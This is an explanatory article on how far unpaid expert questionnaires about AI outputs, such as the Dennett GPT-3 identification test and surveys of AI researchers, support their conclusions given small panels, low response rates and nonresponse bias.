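# Unpaid expert questionnaires on AI outputs: what low response rates and small samples allow one to conclude

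## What an expert questionnaire on AI outputs measures

An expert questionnaire on AI outputs asks specialists to judge material that an AI system has produced, such as a medical answer, a research hypothesis, a short story or a paragraph of philosophy. Each such item is an *output*. Some questionnaires ask specialists to rate outputs on a scale, some to choose between two texts, and some to tell AI outputs from human work. Researchers often email the questionnaire without offering payment, and often only a few of the people they contact complete it. The researchers then publish the result as the view of "experts". Whether the result holds for experts who did not reply depends on how the respondents came to reply and on what exactly they had to judge.

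### Why researchers ask experts

Some AI outputs can be checked without an expert panel. A computer can score a multiple-choice test, and it can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. OpenAI published a version of its model's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in the proof-checking language Lean. Anyone can run the check, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, so readers don't have to rely on the company's word that the mathematics is correct.

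No such check exists for whether a hypothesis deserves a year of laboratory work. AI models can grade hypotheses, but their grades follow expert opinion only loosely. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had scientists rate AI-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, then had AI models rate the same hypotheses. The correlation between the two sets of ratings did not exceed 0.35 on any quality rated, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together exactly. The scientists gave weak ideas very low ratings, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that, on long research answers, an AI judge agreed more with people who knew the general area than with specialists in the exact topic. The less specialised group also deferred to the judge more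 often when it disagreed with them.

Lay readers are cheaper and easier to find than specialists, but they may attend to the wrong things. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical answer, where a novice may notice the tone or length while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right, separates settled practice from disputed practice, and sounds no more certain than the evidence allows. (The lead author's firm, Forum AI, builds expert-based evaluations, so it has a stake in the argument.) *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a small study of AI answers to scholarly questions, is consistent with this. All ten domain experts found incorrect answers without being told what to look for, and five of them worried about plausible but wrong statements that would mislead an outsider.

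The clearest direct comparison comes from fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed pairs of short excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, to 28 readers from graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Nobody knew which excerpt was which. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred the human excerpt for quality by odds of more than seven to one, while the general readers leaned towards the AI excerpt by odds of 1.82 to 1. The trained readers agreed with one another moderately well, but the general readers hardly agreed at all.

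The general readers were not necessarily mistaken. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) pooled five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 judges and found two groups of readers. One group, mostly non-experts, cared about readability and richness of wording, while the other, mostly experts, cared about how a theme develops and how varied the rhetoric is. A researcher who picks experts to judge fiction is therefore partly picking a definition of quality. A question about a medical dose, by contrast, has a correct answer, which an expert is more likely to know. Even on factual questions, though, the reliability of expert judgment depends on the field. Drawing on the psychology of judgment, Goldfarb and colleagues note that intuition becomes reliable where a field has regular patterns and gives its practitioners feedback, and that it tends to fail in tasks such as long-range political prediction.

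### An example: Daniel Dennett's answer among five

In 2022 Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and his collaborators fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 by training it further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. With Dennett's agreement, they asked him ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will, and he wrote a paragraph-long answer to each. They put the same questions to the model and kept the first four answers to each that passed a few mechanical rules on length and wording. The rules excluded about a third of the model's answers, and nobody selected answers by hand for quality.

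*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports on 425 participants in three groups. Each participant had to pick Dennett's answer to a question from five shown in random order, so someone guessing blindly would be right one time in five.

| Group | Participants | How they came to the test | Questions | Mean correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
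| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | Dennett or Strasser nominated and contacted them | 10 | 5.08 | 51% |
| Blog readers | 302 | Followed a link on Schwitzgebel's blog, unpaid | 10 | 4.81 | 48% |
| Online participants | 98 | Paid, through the research platform Prolific | 5 | 1.20 | 24% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80% right. No expert got all ten and only one got nine, according to Schwitzgebel's *Results* (2022), the blog post where he first gave the figures.

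A score of 51% is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Suppose that an expert either recognises the right answer or guesses evenly among the five. Then a share *k* of recognised answers gives a score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/5, and a score of 0.508 implies that *k* is about 0.39. The predicted 80% would have needed 0.75. This assumption is too simple, though. On the question whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, 5 of the 25 experts chose Dennett's answer, exactly the rate expected from blind guessing, but 19 of the other 20 chose one of the same two model answers. Those experts were mistaking the model's answers for Dennett's rather than guessing.

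GPT-3 is many generations behind the models of late 2026, so the 51% is not evidence of what AI can do now. In 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that even the trained readers preferred a newer model's excerpts to those of human writers once the model had been fine-tuned on an author's complete works. The Dennett test is useful for its method, because the researchers openly described how they recruited people and their readers argued about the questions in public.

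### From the target population to the conclusion

Survey researchers use the total survey error framework as a standard way to organise the errors a survey can contain. In *The total survey error framework*, a section of his textbook *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik explains it by imagining the same survey run 1,000 times. *Bias* is the distance between the average of the 1,000 results and the truth, and *variance* is the spread of the results around their average. More respondents reduce the variance, but they don't reduce the bias if the same kind of person fails to respond every time. Salganik also distinguishes two inferences in every survey, one from respondents' answers to what they think, and one from what they think to what the whole population thinks. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, acknowledge that most surveys never estimate all these errors because doing so is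 too expensive, and they see the framework's lasting value in planning. Readers of a finished study can use it as a checklist of possible errors.

The **target population** is all the experts the study is meant to draw conclusions about. If it is vague, errors at later stages of the survey are impossible to judge. The documents of the Dennett project name more than one target population. The public invitation, *The Computerized Philosopher* (2022), mentions blog readers and people with PhDs in philosophy. *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?* (Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, 2022), a draft on the same project, predicts that "professional philosophers" will succeed more than 80% of the time. The 25 people in the table are experts on Dennett. Many professional philosophers have read little of him, so a result about Dennett scholars does not fully test a prediction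 about the profession.

The **sampling frame** is the list of experts from which the researchers invite people. *Coverage error* arises when the list omits part of the target population or includes people outside it. Here Dennett and Strasser supplied the names. Two people who know the field will produce a well-informed list, but one that favours their acquaintances. It might omit a hostile critic who has read all of Dennett's books but never met him, and the results can't show whether such critics would have done better or worse. The blog readers had no sampling frame, since anyone who saw the link could take part.

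**Invited experts.** When researchers draw names from the frame at random, the sample differs somewhat from the population by chance. This difference is called *sampling error*. A *confidence interval* expresses its size as a range. Researchers compute the range so that it would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated random samples, usually 95%. For 25 people the range is wide. The formula also assumes that the experts were drawn at random, not nominated.

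The questions are also a sample. The experts' success rate ranged from 20% on the hardest question to 80% on the easiest, so a different ten questions could have produced a noticeably different average from the same 25 people. The choice of judges can also affect the results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the survey framework to AI evaluation and breaks down the variance in scores on 141 safety items. Differences among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Those judges were AI models, so the figures do not carry over to human panels, but they are a reason to check who was on a panel before checking how its members interpreted the form.

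**Respondents.** The response rate is the number of people who answered divided by the number who were eligible and invited, so it depends on how both groups are counted. A low rate does not by itself make a result wrong. *Nonresponse bias* arises when those who answer differ, on the matter in question, from those who do not. In the Dennett test, scholars who expected to do badly might have declined, which would raise the experts' average. Others might have declined because they thought the exercise was silly, with no obvious effect on the average.

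Schwitzgebel's post gives the number of experts who took part but not the number approached, so the 25 could be nearly everyone approached or a small part of them. It mentions no payment to the experts, only an extra dollar for Prolific participants who got three of five right. Bao and colleagues report more about recruitment. They invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 supplied usable ratings after the researchers removed careless ones.

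*Measurement error* is the gap between a respondent's answer and the judgment the question was meant to capture. The blog readers found one such gap within days. The form asked them to pick Dennett's own answer and also to rate how much each answer resembled something Dennett might say. One of the model's answers referred to his book *Freedom Evolves* as coming out the following year. A commenter under the invitation objected that Dennett might have said exactly this around 2002 but could not have written it in 2022, and asked which question he was supposed to answer. An expert who rejected that answer because of the date showed knowledge of Dennett's bibliography rather than an ability to recognize his thinking.

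The researchers had tried to remove such cues. They standardised the dashes and quotation marks, though one reader reported looking for the dashes anyway. Schwitzgebel later found that he had cut three of the model's 40 answers to the wrong length, one of them on the robot question, the hardest of the ten. He judged that leaving out the three affected questions would not materially change the result, since the other two were among the easiest. Dennett's own answers may also have misled people. One commenter under the results post suggested that participants knew him mainly from his papers and books, where he would be less quippy than in the two replies Schwitzgebel had quoted.

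The last step is to draw a conclusion from the answers, and authors can get this wrong even with perfect data. The rating question made the model's success look less striking than the picking question did. On a five-point scale, the experts gave Dennett's answers 3.5 on average and the model's 2.3. Schwitzgebel stressed that the quiz was not a Turing test, in which a person converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. He had no doubt that in a real conversation the experts would soon have noticed that they were talking to one.

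Anna Strasser's *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) argues from the Dennett scores and earlier experiments on news articles that people's ability to tell human from machine text no longer identifies machine text "beyond doubt". This broad claim needs little evidence. It holds if a fair number of specialists make mistakes, and correcting any plausible fault in the list of invitees would not overturn it. The claim that "experts recognise Dennett about half the time" sounds more modest but is much easier to get wrong, because it estimates a rate for a whole population, and every error from the sampling frame onwards can change that estimate.

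### What to ask of any such study

These questions apply to any expert questionnaire on AI outputs, including the Dennett test. They are easiest to answer in this order because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. About which experts and which outputs do the authors make their claim, and what share of the eligible people they invited answered?
2. Might the experts who stayed away have judged differently from those who replied?
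3. Did the researchers pay, how long was the form, and how might both have affected who answered and how carefully?
4. How uncertain is the result merely because the panel is small?
5. How many outputs did each expert judge, and did the analysis allow for the likeness between judgments by the same person?
6. Do the respondents resemble the non-respondents on the traits that the researchers know for both?
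7. How much likelier would experts of one opinion have to be to answer, compared with those of the opposite opinion, before the conclusion failed?
8. After all that, which claim can the study still support?

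## Stating the claim and working out the response rate

A reader should identify what a study claims before judging whether enough people answered, because twenty-five replies can be ample evidence for one claim and almost none for another. Most claims from questionnaires on AI outputs are of four kinds, each needing different evidence.

### Four kinds of claim

The easiest claim to support is that at least one expert found a fatal error. One verified case proves it, however few people replied and however the researchers found them. In the Dennett test, one blog commenter pointed out that one of the model's answers treated a book some twenty years old as forthcoming. The reported error still needs checking, since experts make mistakes too, and one error doesn't show how common such errors are. The opposite claim, that no expert found an error, is much weaker because it depends on who looked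 and how carefully.

"Most experts approve" is an estimate of a share of a whole population, so it needs respondents who resemble that population. Authors often report a share of outputs instead, and readers can mistake it for a share of experts. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), a review of human evaluations in medicine, describes a study in which expert raters judged ChatGPT's suggestions for 40 ear, nose and throat cases. The raters found the diagnoses plausible in 90% of the cases. To estimate the share of specialists who approve of ChatGPT's diagnoses, researchers would have to invite many specialists from a list that covers the specialty.

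A claim that experts prefer A to B is easier to support in one respect. The same people judge both, so the effect of a harsh rater largely cancels out. The researchers still need enough judgments, and the preference must not vary with people's willingness to answer. The AI conference AAAI tried out AI-written reviews of papers submitted to its 2026 meeting and attached a questionnaire to every review, human or AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses, which favoured the AI reviews, more strongly among the papers' authors than among reviewers and chairs. The paper warns of self-selection, and the timing of the questionnaire could have contributed to it. Authors whose papers failed in the first phase received the form together with the rejection, and those who thought a human reviewer had misread their paper had more reason to fill it in than contented authors did.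 If many authors behaved that way, the responses would overstate the preference for AI reviews, and ten times as many responses would not correct this.

The last kind of claim is that experts cannot tell two things apart, meaning that a difference is absent or too small to matter. A small panel often fails to detect a difference that exists. On the robot question in the Dennett test, 5 of 25 experts picked the real answer, the number expected from guessing. But if 30% of all Dennett experts could pick it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, a random panel of 25 would still give five or fewer correct answers about one time in five. To support this claim, researchers have to say how large a difference would matter and then collect enough answers to rule out a difference of that size. Careless respondents are a particular problem here because their guesses push the score towards chance,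 which makes the claim look better supported than it is.

Each of these claims has a more modest version that covers only the people who replied, such as "most of our respondents preferred A". This version needs no assumption about the people who didn't reply. The problem arises when a paper's abstract replaces "our respondents" with "experts", because the claim then covers those people too.

### One survey, stage by stage

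Claims about what most experts think or prefer depend on who replied, so a reader needs to know how many people the researchers lost at each stage. Few questionnaires on AI outputs come with enough detail to work this out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) does, and although it surveys AI researchers' forecasts, the response rate is calculated the same way. In October 2023, the researchers emailed people who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues. They offered payment, after a small trial showed that it raised the response rate.

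| Stage | People | Share of names |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected from publications | about 21,800 | 100% |
| Email address found | 20,066 | 92% |
| Email did not bounce | 18,459 | 85% |
| Opened the questionnaire | 3,270 | 15% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 13% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 12% |

The survey team could not find addresses for about 1,700 people and so never invited them, which is coverage error. Another 1,607 messages bounced or failed. Of the researchers whose addresses worked, 15,189 never opened the questionnaire, 492 opened it but answered nothing, and 128 started answering but did not finish.

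The published response rate is 15%, which is 2,778 divided by 18,459. Counting only people who finished lowers it to 14.4%. Dividing the finishers by all the addresses, including those that bounced, gives 13.2%, and dividing them by all the names gives 12.2%. All four figures are calculated correctly, but the last is not strictly a response rate, since it includes people who never received an invitation. It is the share of the population the researchers set out to study that gave complete answers.

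The rule for counting responses can reverse a comparison between two surveys, though a gap between 12% and 15% would rarely change anyone's conclusion. Grace and colleagues give response rates of 17% for their 2022 survey and 15% for 2023. But only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished in 2022, against 95% in 2023. Counting only those who finished, the rate rose from about 12% to 14.4%.

### The standard definitions

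The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, publishes six definitions of the response rate, numbered RR1 to RR6. They differ in whether they count a partly finished questionnaire as a response and in how they treat people who may not have been eligible.

Let *I* be the number of people who finished, *P* the number who answered only part, *N* the number of eligible people who did not answer, and *U* the number whose eligibility nobody knows. Let *e* be the estimated share of *U* who are eligible. Then:

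- RR1 = *I* / (*I* + *P* + *N* + *U*)
- RR3 = *I* / (*I* + *P* + *N* + *eU*)
- RR5 = *I* / (*I* + *P* + *N*)

RR2, RR4 and RR6 use the same denominators as RR1, RR3 and RR5 respectively, but add *P* to the numerator. RR1 is the lowest of the six because it treats every doubtful case as an eligible person who failed to answer. RR6 is the highest because it leaves every doubtful case out of the denominator and counts partial answers.

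If the 1,607 failed addresses in the 2023 survey are treated as the doubtful cases, RR1 is 13.2%, RR2 is 13.8%, RR5 is 14.4% and RR6 is 15.0%. The published 15% is RR6, the highest of the six rates. RR6 is strictly appropriate only if none of the failed addresses belonged to an eligible person, which is unlikely because the researchers took the names from the venues' own publications. RR2 arguably fits better, though it is a little over one percentage point lower.

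Eligibility is a bigger problem when researchers can't see it from the list. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted people who had reviewed papers for journals or conferences, but they had a list of authors. They emailed 3,010 from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Of the 120 who finished the form and passed its attention checks, only one had never reviewed. That suggests an *e* of about 99%, which would leave the response rate almost unchanged. But this estimate comes from respondents, and authors who had never reviewed may have ignored an email about reviewing. In that case, *e* is lower and the true response rate among reviewers is higher.

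### Published rates among researchers

Published response rates are hard to compare because research teams count responses at different stages. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to fill in an unpaid questionnaire. People started 7,595 questionnaires and completed 5,318, and the team analysed the 4,260 completed ones that had a "yes" on the consent form. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6% and cites RR6, so the figure includes every questionnaire started. The rate would be 5.3% if it included only completed questionnaires and 4.3% if it included only those analysed.

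AI Impacts, the research project behind the 2023 survey, gives response rates in its methods *FAQ* of 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues and 15% for its own survey. The 4% matches the share analysed, while the 15% counts anyone who answered even one question. If both rates are calculated as finished questionnaires divided by emails sent, they are 5.3% and 13.2%, so AI Impacts' rate was about two and a half times as high, rather than nearly four.

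Researchers who surveyed scientists in Poland counted responses in a similarly generous way. They invited 65,300 people, of whom 13,694 opened the form and 11,315 completed it. *Success in Science* (2026) reports a final response rate of 20.97%, which counts everyone who opened the form. Counting only those who completed it gives 17.3%.

Smaller surveys have similar quirks in how they report response rates. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, reports a 10.6% response rate for 53 participants out of 515 invited, although those figures give 10.3%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) counts as a respondent anyone who completed at least the first question.

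| Survey | People asked | Published rate | What the published rate counts | Finished, as a share of people asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Success in Science* | 65,300 | 20.97% | opened the form | 17.3% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 survey | about 4,300 | 17% | any answer | about 12% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 18,459 | 15% | any answer | 14.4% |
| *Expert Survey* | 515 | 10.6% | assessed at least one research area | 10.3% |
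| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 7.6% | started the form | 5.3% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | about 9,400 | 6.2% | answered the first question | 5.3% |
| Fang and colleagues, CHI authors | 3,010 | 4.25% | completed the form | 4.25% |
| Fang and colleagues, AAAI authors | 3,445 | 2.84% | completed the form | 2.84% |

"People asked" means those whose addresses worked for the two surveys by Grace and colleagues and for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, and everyone invited for the other surveys. Counting only valid answers would lower the response rates in the last two rows to 4.0% and 2.4%.

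Grace and colleagues' 15% response rate is ordinary by the standards they cite. A 2003 analysis found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, 524 of 2,652 people took part, or 20%. These comparisons can show whether recruitment went about as well as usual, but not whether the people who answered think like those who didn't.

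### When no rate exists

Some studies have no response rate because nobody knows how many people received the invitation. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers how they check citations. They emailed 300 people drawn at random from programme committees and author lists, and also posted the link on social media. They received 97 replies, of which 94 were valid. The response rate to the emails could be anywhere from zero to 32%, depending on how many replies came through social media. The paper's introduction describes a survey "to 97 researchers" with 94 valid responses, which readers could mistake for a response rate of 97%.

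Survey software can produce the same mistake. *A Survey for What Developers Require in AI-powered Tools* (2025) recruited participants through nearly 500 emails and a LinkedIn campaign. Removing duplicate and empty forms left 99 participants, 85 of whom reached the last page. The survey platform Qualtrics reported a "response rate" of 92%. That figure is puzzling even as a completion rate, since 85 of 99 is 86%, and it doesn't measure how many people saw the invitation and ignored it.

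Other teams say they cannot compute a response rate. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how people review code changes written by AI, also combined email with LinkedIn. Of its 261 records, it excluded one without consent and 21 that were mostly blank, leaving 239. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) used a list of 18,851 university addresses along with newsletters and online groups. Even with the size of the list known, the rate could not be computed because anyone could forward the link. With an open call, counting clicks can measure part of the loss. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) recorded 1,124 people who clicked the link, 171 who began the main questions and 144 who completed them. So 85% of those who clicked never began the main questions, and nobody knows how many people saw the call and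 did not click.

Nominated experts raise a different problem, because the response rate covers only the people someone thought to nominate. Researchers can count the people they approached, and Schwitzgebel's team could have published that number for the Dennett experts. If it had been 30, the response rate would have been 83% of the people Dennett and Strasser thought of, rather than 83% of Dennett scholars. In snowball recruitment, participants suggest further participants, so the list grows during the study and depends on who happened to be recruited first. Fang and colleagues recruited this way, and through their own contacts, for the 12 interviews that preceded their survey.

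An overall response rate can also hide differences between groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a 10% response rate among the 1,090 people emailed. Most were authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but the list also included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in an AI safety fellowship, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. The fellows could have answered far more often than the conference authors without changing the overall 10%, and that would matter a good deal in a survey about existential risk. Separate rates for each group would show whether they did.

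Finally, the number of responses can exceed the number of people who responded. AAAI attached its form to every review, so one author could fill in several, and the 5,834 responses may have come from far fewer people.

### What a report must state

Two general checklists cover most of this. CHERRIES, a 2004 checklist for web surveys, separates the share of site visitors who go on to the survey, the share of those people who then agree to take part, and the share of participants who finish. By its definitions, the 92% that Qualtrics reported would be a completion rate. CROSS, a 2021 checklist for surveys of any kind, includes the number of people at each stage, preferably shown in a flow diagram, and the formula used to calculate the response rate.

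*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) is for judging the risk of bias in medical studies where people evaluate a language model's answers. Its five parts cover the questions put to the model, the reference answers, the model's answers, the evaluators and the outcomes. According to the tool, a study should describe how the researchers selected the evaluators and whether the evaluators knew which answers came from AI. In a trial on only 16 studies, two raters agreed on 86% of items.

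The tool has no item on response rates. It does ask researchers to report ratings that evaluators left out and to consider whether the gaps were random, but this concerns people who joined the panel. A reader could work through the whole form without ever learning that 97% of the invited experts had declined. The general checklists and the new tool therefore complement each other. Together with the cases above, they suggest that a report should give:

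- the population that the claim concerns, and who compiled the list of invitees and how
- how many people the researchers invited through each channel, and how many invitations failed
- how many people opened the form, began it and finished it, and how many the researchers excluded and why
- the response rate with its formula, or a statement that no rate exists and the reason
- the number of people behind the judgments as well as the number of judgments
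- how the researchers chose the outputs, and whether the judges knew which ones came from AI

Published evaluations often omit even the basic items. Tam and colleagues examined 142 human evaluations of language models in health care that appeared up to February 2024. The evaluators did not know the source of the answers in 41 of them and knew it in 20, while 80 gave no explicit information on this. Ye and colleagues cite a review of 168 studies on medical questions. The reviewers rated only 40 as having a low risk of bias, though they used a general scale that suits such studies poorly.

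Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 health-care studies and found that evaluation panels generally had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty. Tam and colleagues found a median of two evaluators in studies of clinical decision support, where a wrong answer can do the most harm. For work aimed at clinicians, researchers mostly recruited evaluators from a single institution. Such a study can have a 100% response rate and still include only the researchers' colleagues.

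## How experts who do not answer distort the result

To judge the effect of nonresponse, a reader needs to know both the response rate and how differently the experts who did not reply would have answered. Counts of emails and replies give only the response rate.

### The basic formula

Call the response rate *r*, the respondents' average answer *A*, and the average answer that the nonrespondents would have given *S*. The average for everyone invited is *rA* + (1 − *r*)*S*. A study that reports *A* instead is wrong by *A* − *rA* − (1 − *r*)*S*, which simplifies to (1 − *r*)(*A* − *S*). In words:

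bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

On a yes/no question, the mean is the share who say yes.

Suppose that researchers email 200 specialists to ask whether they approve of a set of AI outputs. Thirty answer, a response rate of 15%, and 18 of the 30 (60%) approve. If 40% of the 170 who did not answer (68 people) would also have approved, then 86 of the 200 approve, or 43%. The survey shows majority approval when most of the specialists do not approve. It overstates approval by 17 percentage points, which is the share who did not answer (0.85) multiplied by the 20-point gap in approval between those who answered and those who did not.

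The sampling margin for 30 answers, meaning the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95% confidence interval, is also about 17 points. If the researchers emailed 20,000 specialists and 3,000 replied, the margin would shrink to less than 2 points, but the bias would still be 17 points. The study would report 60%, with an interval from about 58% to 62%, although the true figure was 43%.

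The formula also shows that the bias differs little between one low response rate and another. If respondents and nonrespondents differ by 20 points, the bias is 10 points at a response rate of 50%, 17 points at 15% and 19 points at 5%. A reader who dismisses a study for its 5% rate but trusts one with 15% is assuming that the gap is smaller in the second study, and the rate alone is no evidence of that.

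### When opinion affects the chance of replying

The basic formula divides experts into two fixed groups, but the same person might answer in a quiet week and ignore the email in a busy one. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, therefore gives each person a probability of taking part. The bias is then approximately:

bias ≈ covariance between the chance of answering and the opinion ÷ mean chance of answering

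Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For a yes/no question, the covariance between experts' opinions and their chances of answering is the share who would say yes, times the share who would say no, times the difference between the two groups' chances of answering. In the example, 18 of the 86 approvers answered (20.9%), against 12 of the 114 others (10.5%). The covariance is 0.43 × 0.57 × 0.104 = 0.0255. Dividing it by the mean chance of answering, 0.15, again gives 17 points.

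Experts who do not answer for reasons unrelated to their opinions do not bias the average, however many of them there are. *Getting physicians to open the survey* (Ziegenfuss, Burmeister and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of general practitioners who had not returned questionnaires, 34% of whom said that the form "got lost in a pile of paper work". Specialists might likewise lose an email about AI outputs for reasons that have nothing to do with their view of AI.

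The statistician Xiao-Li Meng uses what each person actually did instead of their chance of doing it. In the notation of Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, *R* is 1 for everyone in the population who answered and 0 for everyone else, *G* is the opinion, and *f* is the share of the population who answered. The respondents' average is the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives Meng's identity:

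error = correlation between answering and opinion × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × standard deviation of the opinion

The identity is exact for any survey, random or not, as long as the recorded answers match what respondents think. Because *f* is the share of the whole population that answered, it equals the response rate only when the researchers invited everyone in that population.

Even a correlation of 0.05 between whether experts reply and how they would answer can distort the result. Suppose a fraction *f* = 15% of the population reply to a yes/no question on which the population divides evenly, so that the standard deviation is 0.5. The error is then 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.5, or about 6 percentage points, where 2.38 is the square root of (1 − *f*)/*f*. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent random answers that would be as accurate as these replies, is *f*/(1 − *f*) divided by the squared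 correlation, or about 70. So 1,500 replies from a population of 10,000 specialists would be only as accurate as about 70 random ones, and so would 15,000 replies from 100,000.

The table applies the same correlation to other response levels.

| Share of population who answered | Share of approvers who answered | Share of the others who answered | Error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
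| 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 2.5 points | 400 |
| 15% | 16.8% | 13.2% | 6 points | 70 |
| 5% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 11 points | 21 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 25 points | 4 |

When 15% of experts answer, a correlation of 0.05 between approving and replying reflects a mild difference in reply rates between approvers and the others. When 1% answer, the same correlation means that approvers reply three times as often. Meng points out that the largest possible correlation at 1% is about 0.1, so a value of 0.05 is half the maximum, even though it looks small. The two groups' reply rates are therefore a better guide than a single value of the correlation applied across studies.

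The error, measured in the standard errors of a random sample, also grows with the size of the population. It equals the correlation times √(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of people in the population. For a community of 200 specialists, a correlation of 0.05 gives 0.7 standard errors, which is within the range of ordinary chance. For a population of 99,516, the number of AI authors whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited, it gives 16 standard errors. Selection is then the main source of error, and a confidence interval around the result would almost never contain the true value.

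Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large election survey, he estimated the correlation between answering and supporting Donald Trump at about −0.005. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen people. He calls this the Big Data Paradox, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that a survey with about 250,000 replies a week overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog discussion of the problem, explains that the paradox arises because researchers compute error bars from sampling error alone instead of total error.

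Meng could calculate the correlation because the election revealed the true vote. The sample alone gives no direct information about the correlation, since everyone in it answered. Researchers who survey specialists about AI outputs have no equivalent record of what all specialists think, so they have to argue for a plausible value from outside evidence.

### Does the response rate predict the bias?

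The best-known comparison of response rates with measured nonresponse bias is a 2008 meta-analysis by Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, which covered 959 estimates from 59 surveys. According to Wagner (2017), in *Response rates and responsive design*, they found very little correlation between the response rate and the size of the bias. This is partly because the same respondents can give an accurate picture of one matter and a distorted picture of another. Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008), in *Issues Facing the Field*, noted that nonresponse error commonly varies more among the estimates of one survey than between surveys.

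Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reanalysed the same data using one combined bias score for each survey. These scores were more closely related to the response rate than the biases of single estimates were, although Wagner notes that the strength of the relationship depended on how they combined the estimates. They concluded that a higher response rate can reduce the bias averaged over all the estimates in a survey, which is compatible with the original finding about single estimates. But an average over many questions offers limited reassurance for a study of AI outputs that rests on one main question.

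Studies with other designs have mostly supported the sceptical view of response rates. Hendra and Hill (2019), in *Rethinking Response Rates*, used a US evaluation of employment programmes in which interviewers had approached 12,000 people in 16 identical surveys. From the records of how each case ended, they simulated what the bias would have been at lower response rates and found "scant relationship" between response rate and bias. They also found that pursuing a high rate lengthens the fieldwork, which can introduce measurement problems.

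The Pew Research Center ran its usual five-day survey, which had a 25% response rate, alongside a longer and more rigorous one, which had a 50% response rate. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) reports that the results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. The comparison tests whether more effort to get responses changes the results, but not whether the half of the sample who still did not respond had the same views as those who did.

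*Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) examined 776 European surveys conducted between 1999 and 2020. Response rates fell over that period, but bias did not rise. The study measured bias in respondents' sex, which all the surveys record, but a sample balanced by sex can still be unrepresentative in its opinions. The paper limits its conclusion to high-quality surveys that began with random samples. It also cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers in which higher response rates were associated with lower bias.

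There is less evidence from professionals with response rates near those of expert questionnaires. Ziegenfuss and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 2,000 US physicians and sent it again to the 1,250 who had not replied. In the second mailing, a bright sticker announcing a $25 payment made no significant difference to the response rate, which was 15.9% with the sticker and 14.2% without. The 188 physicians who replied did not differ significantly from the 1,062 who still did not in age, sex, region or type of practice. But the questionnaire asked about moral beliefs and controversial topics in health care. The researchers could not compare the two groups' opinions on those, and similar ages and regions are weak evidence that the opinions matched.

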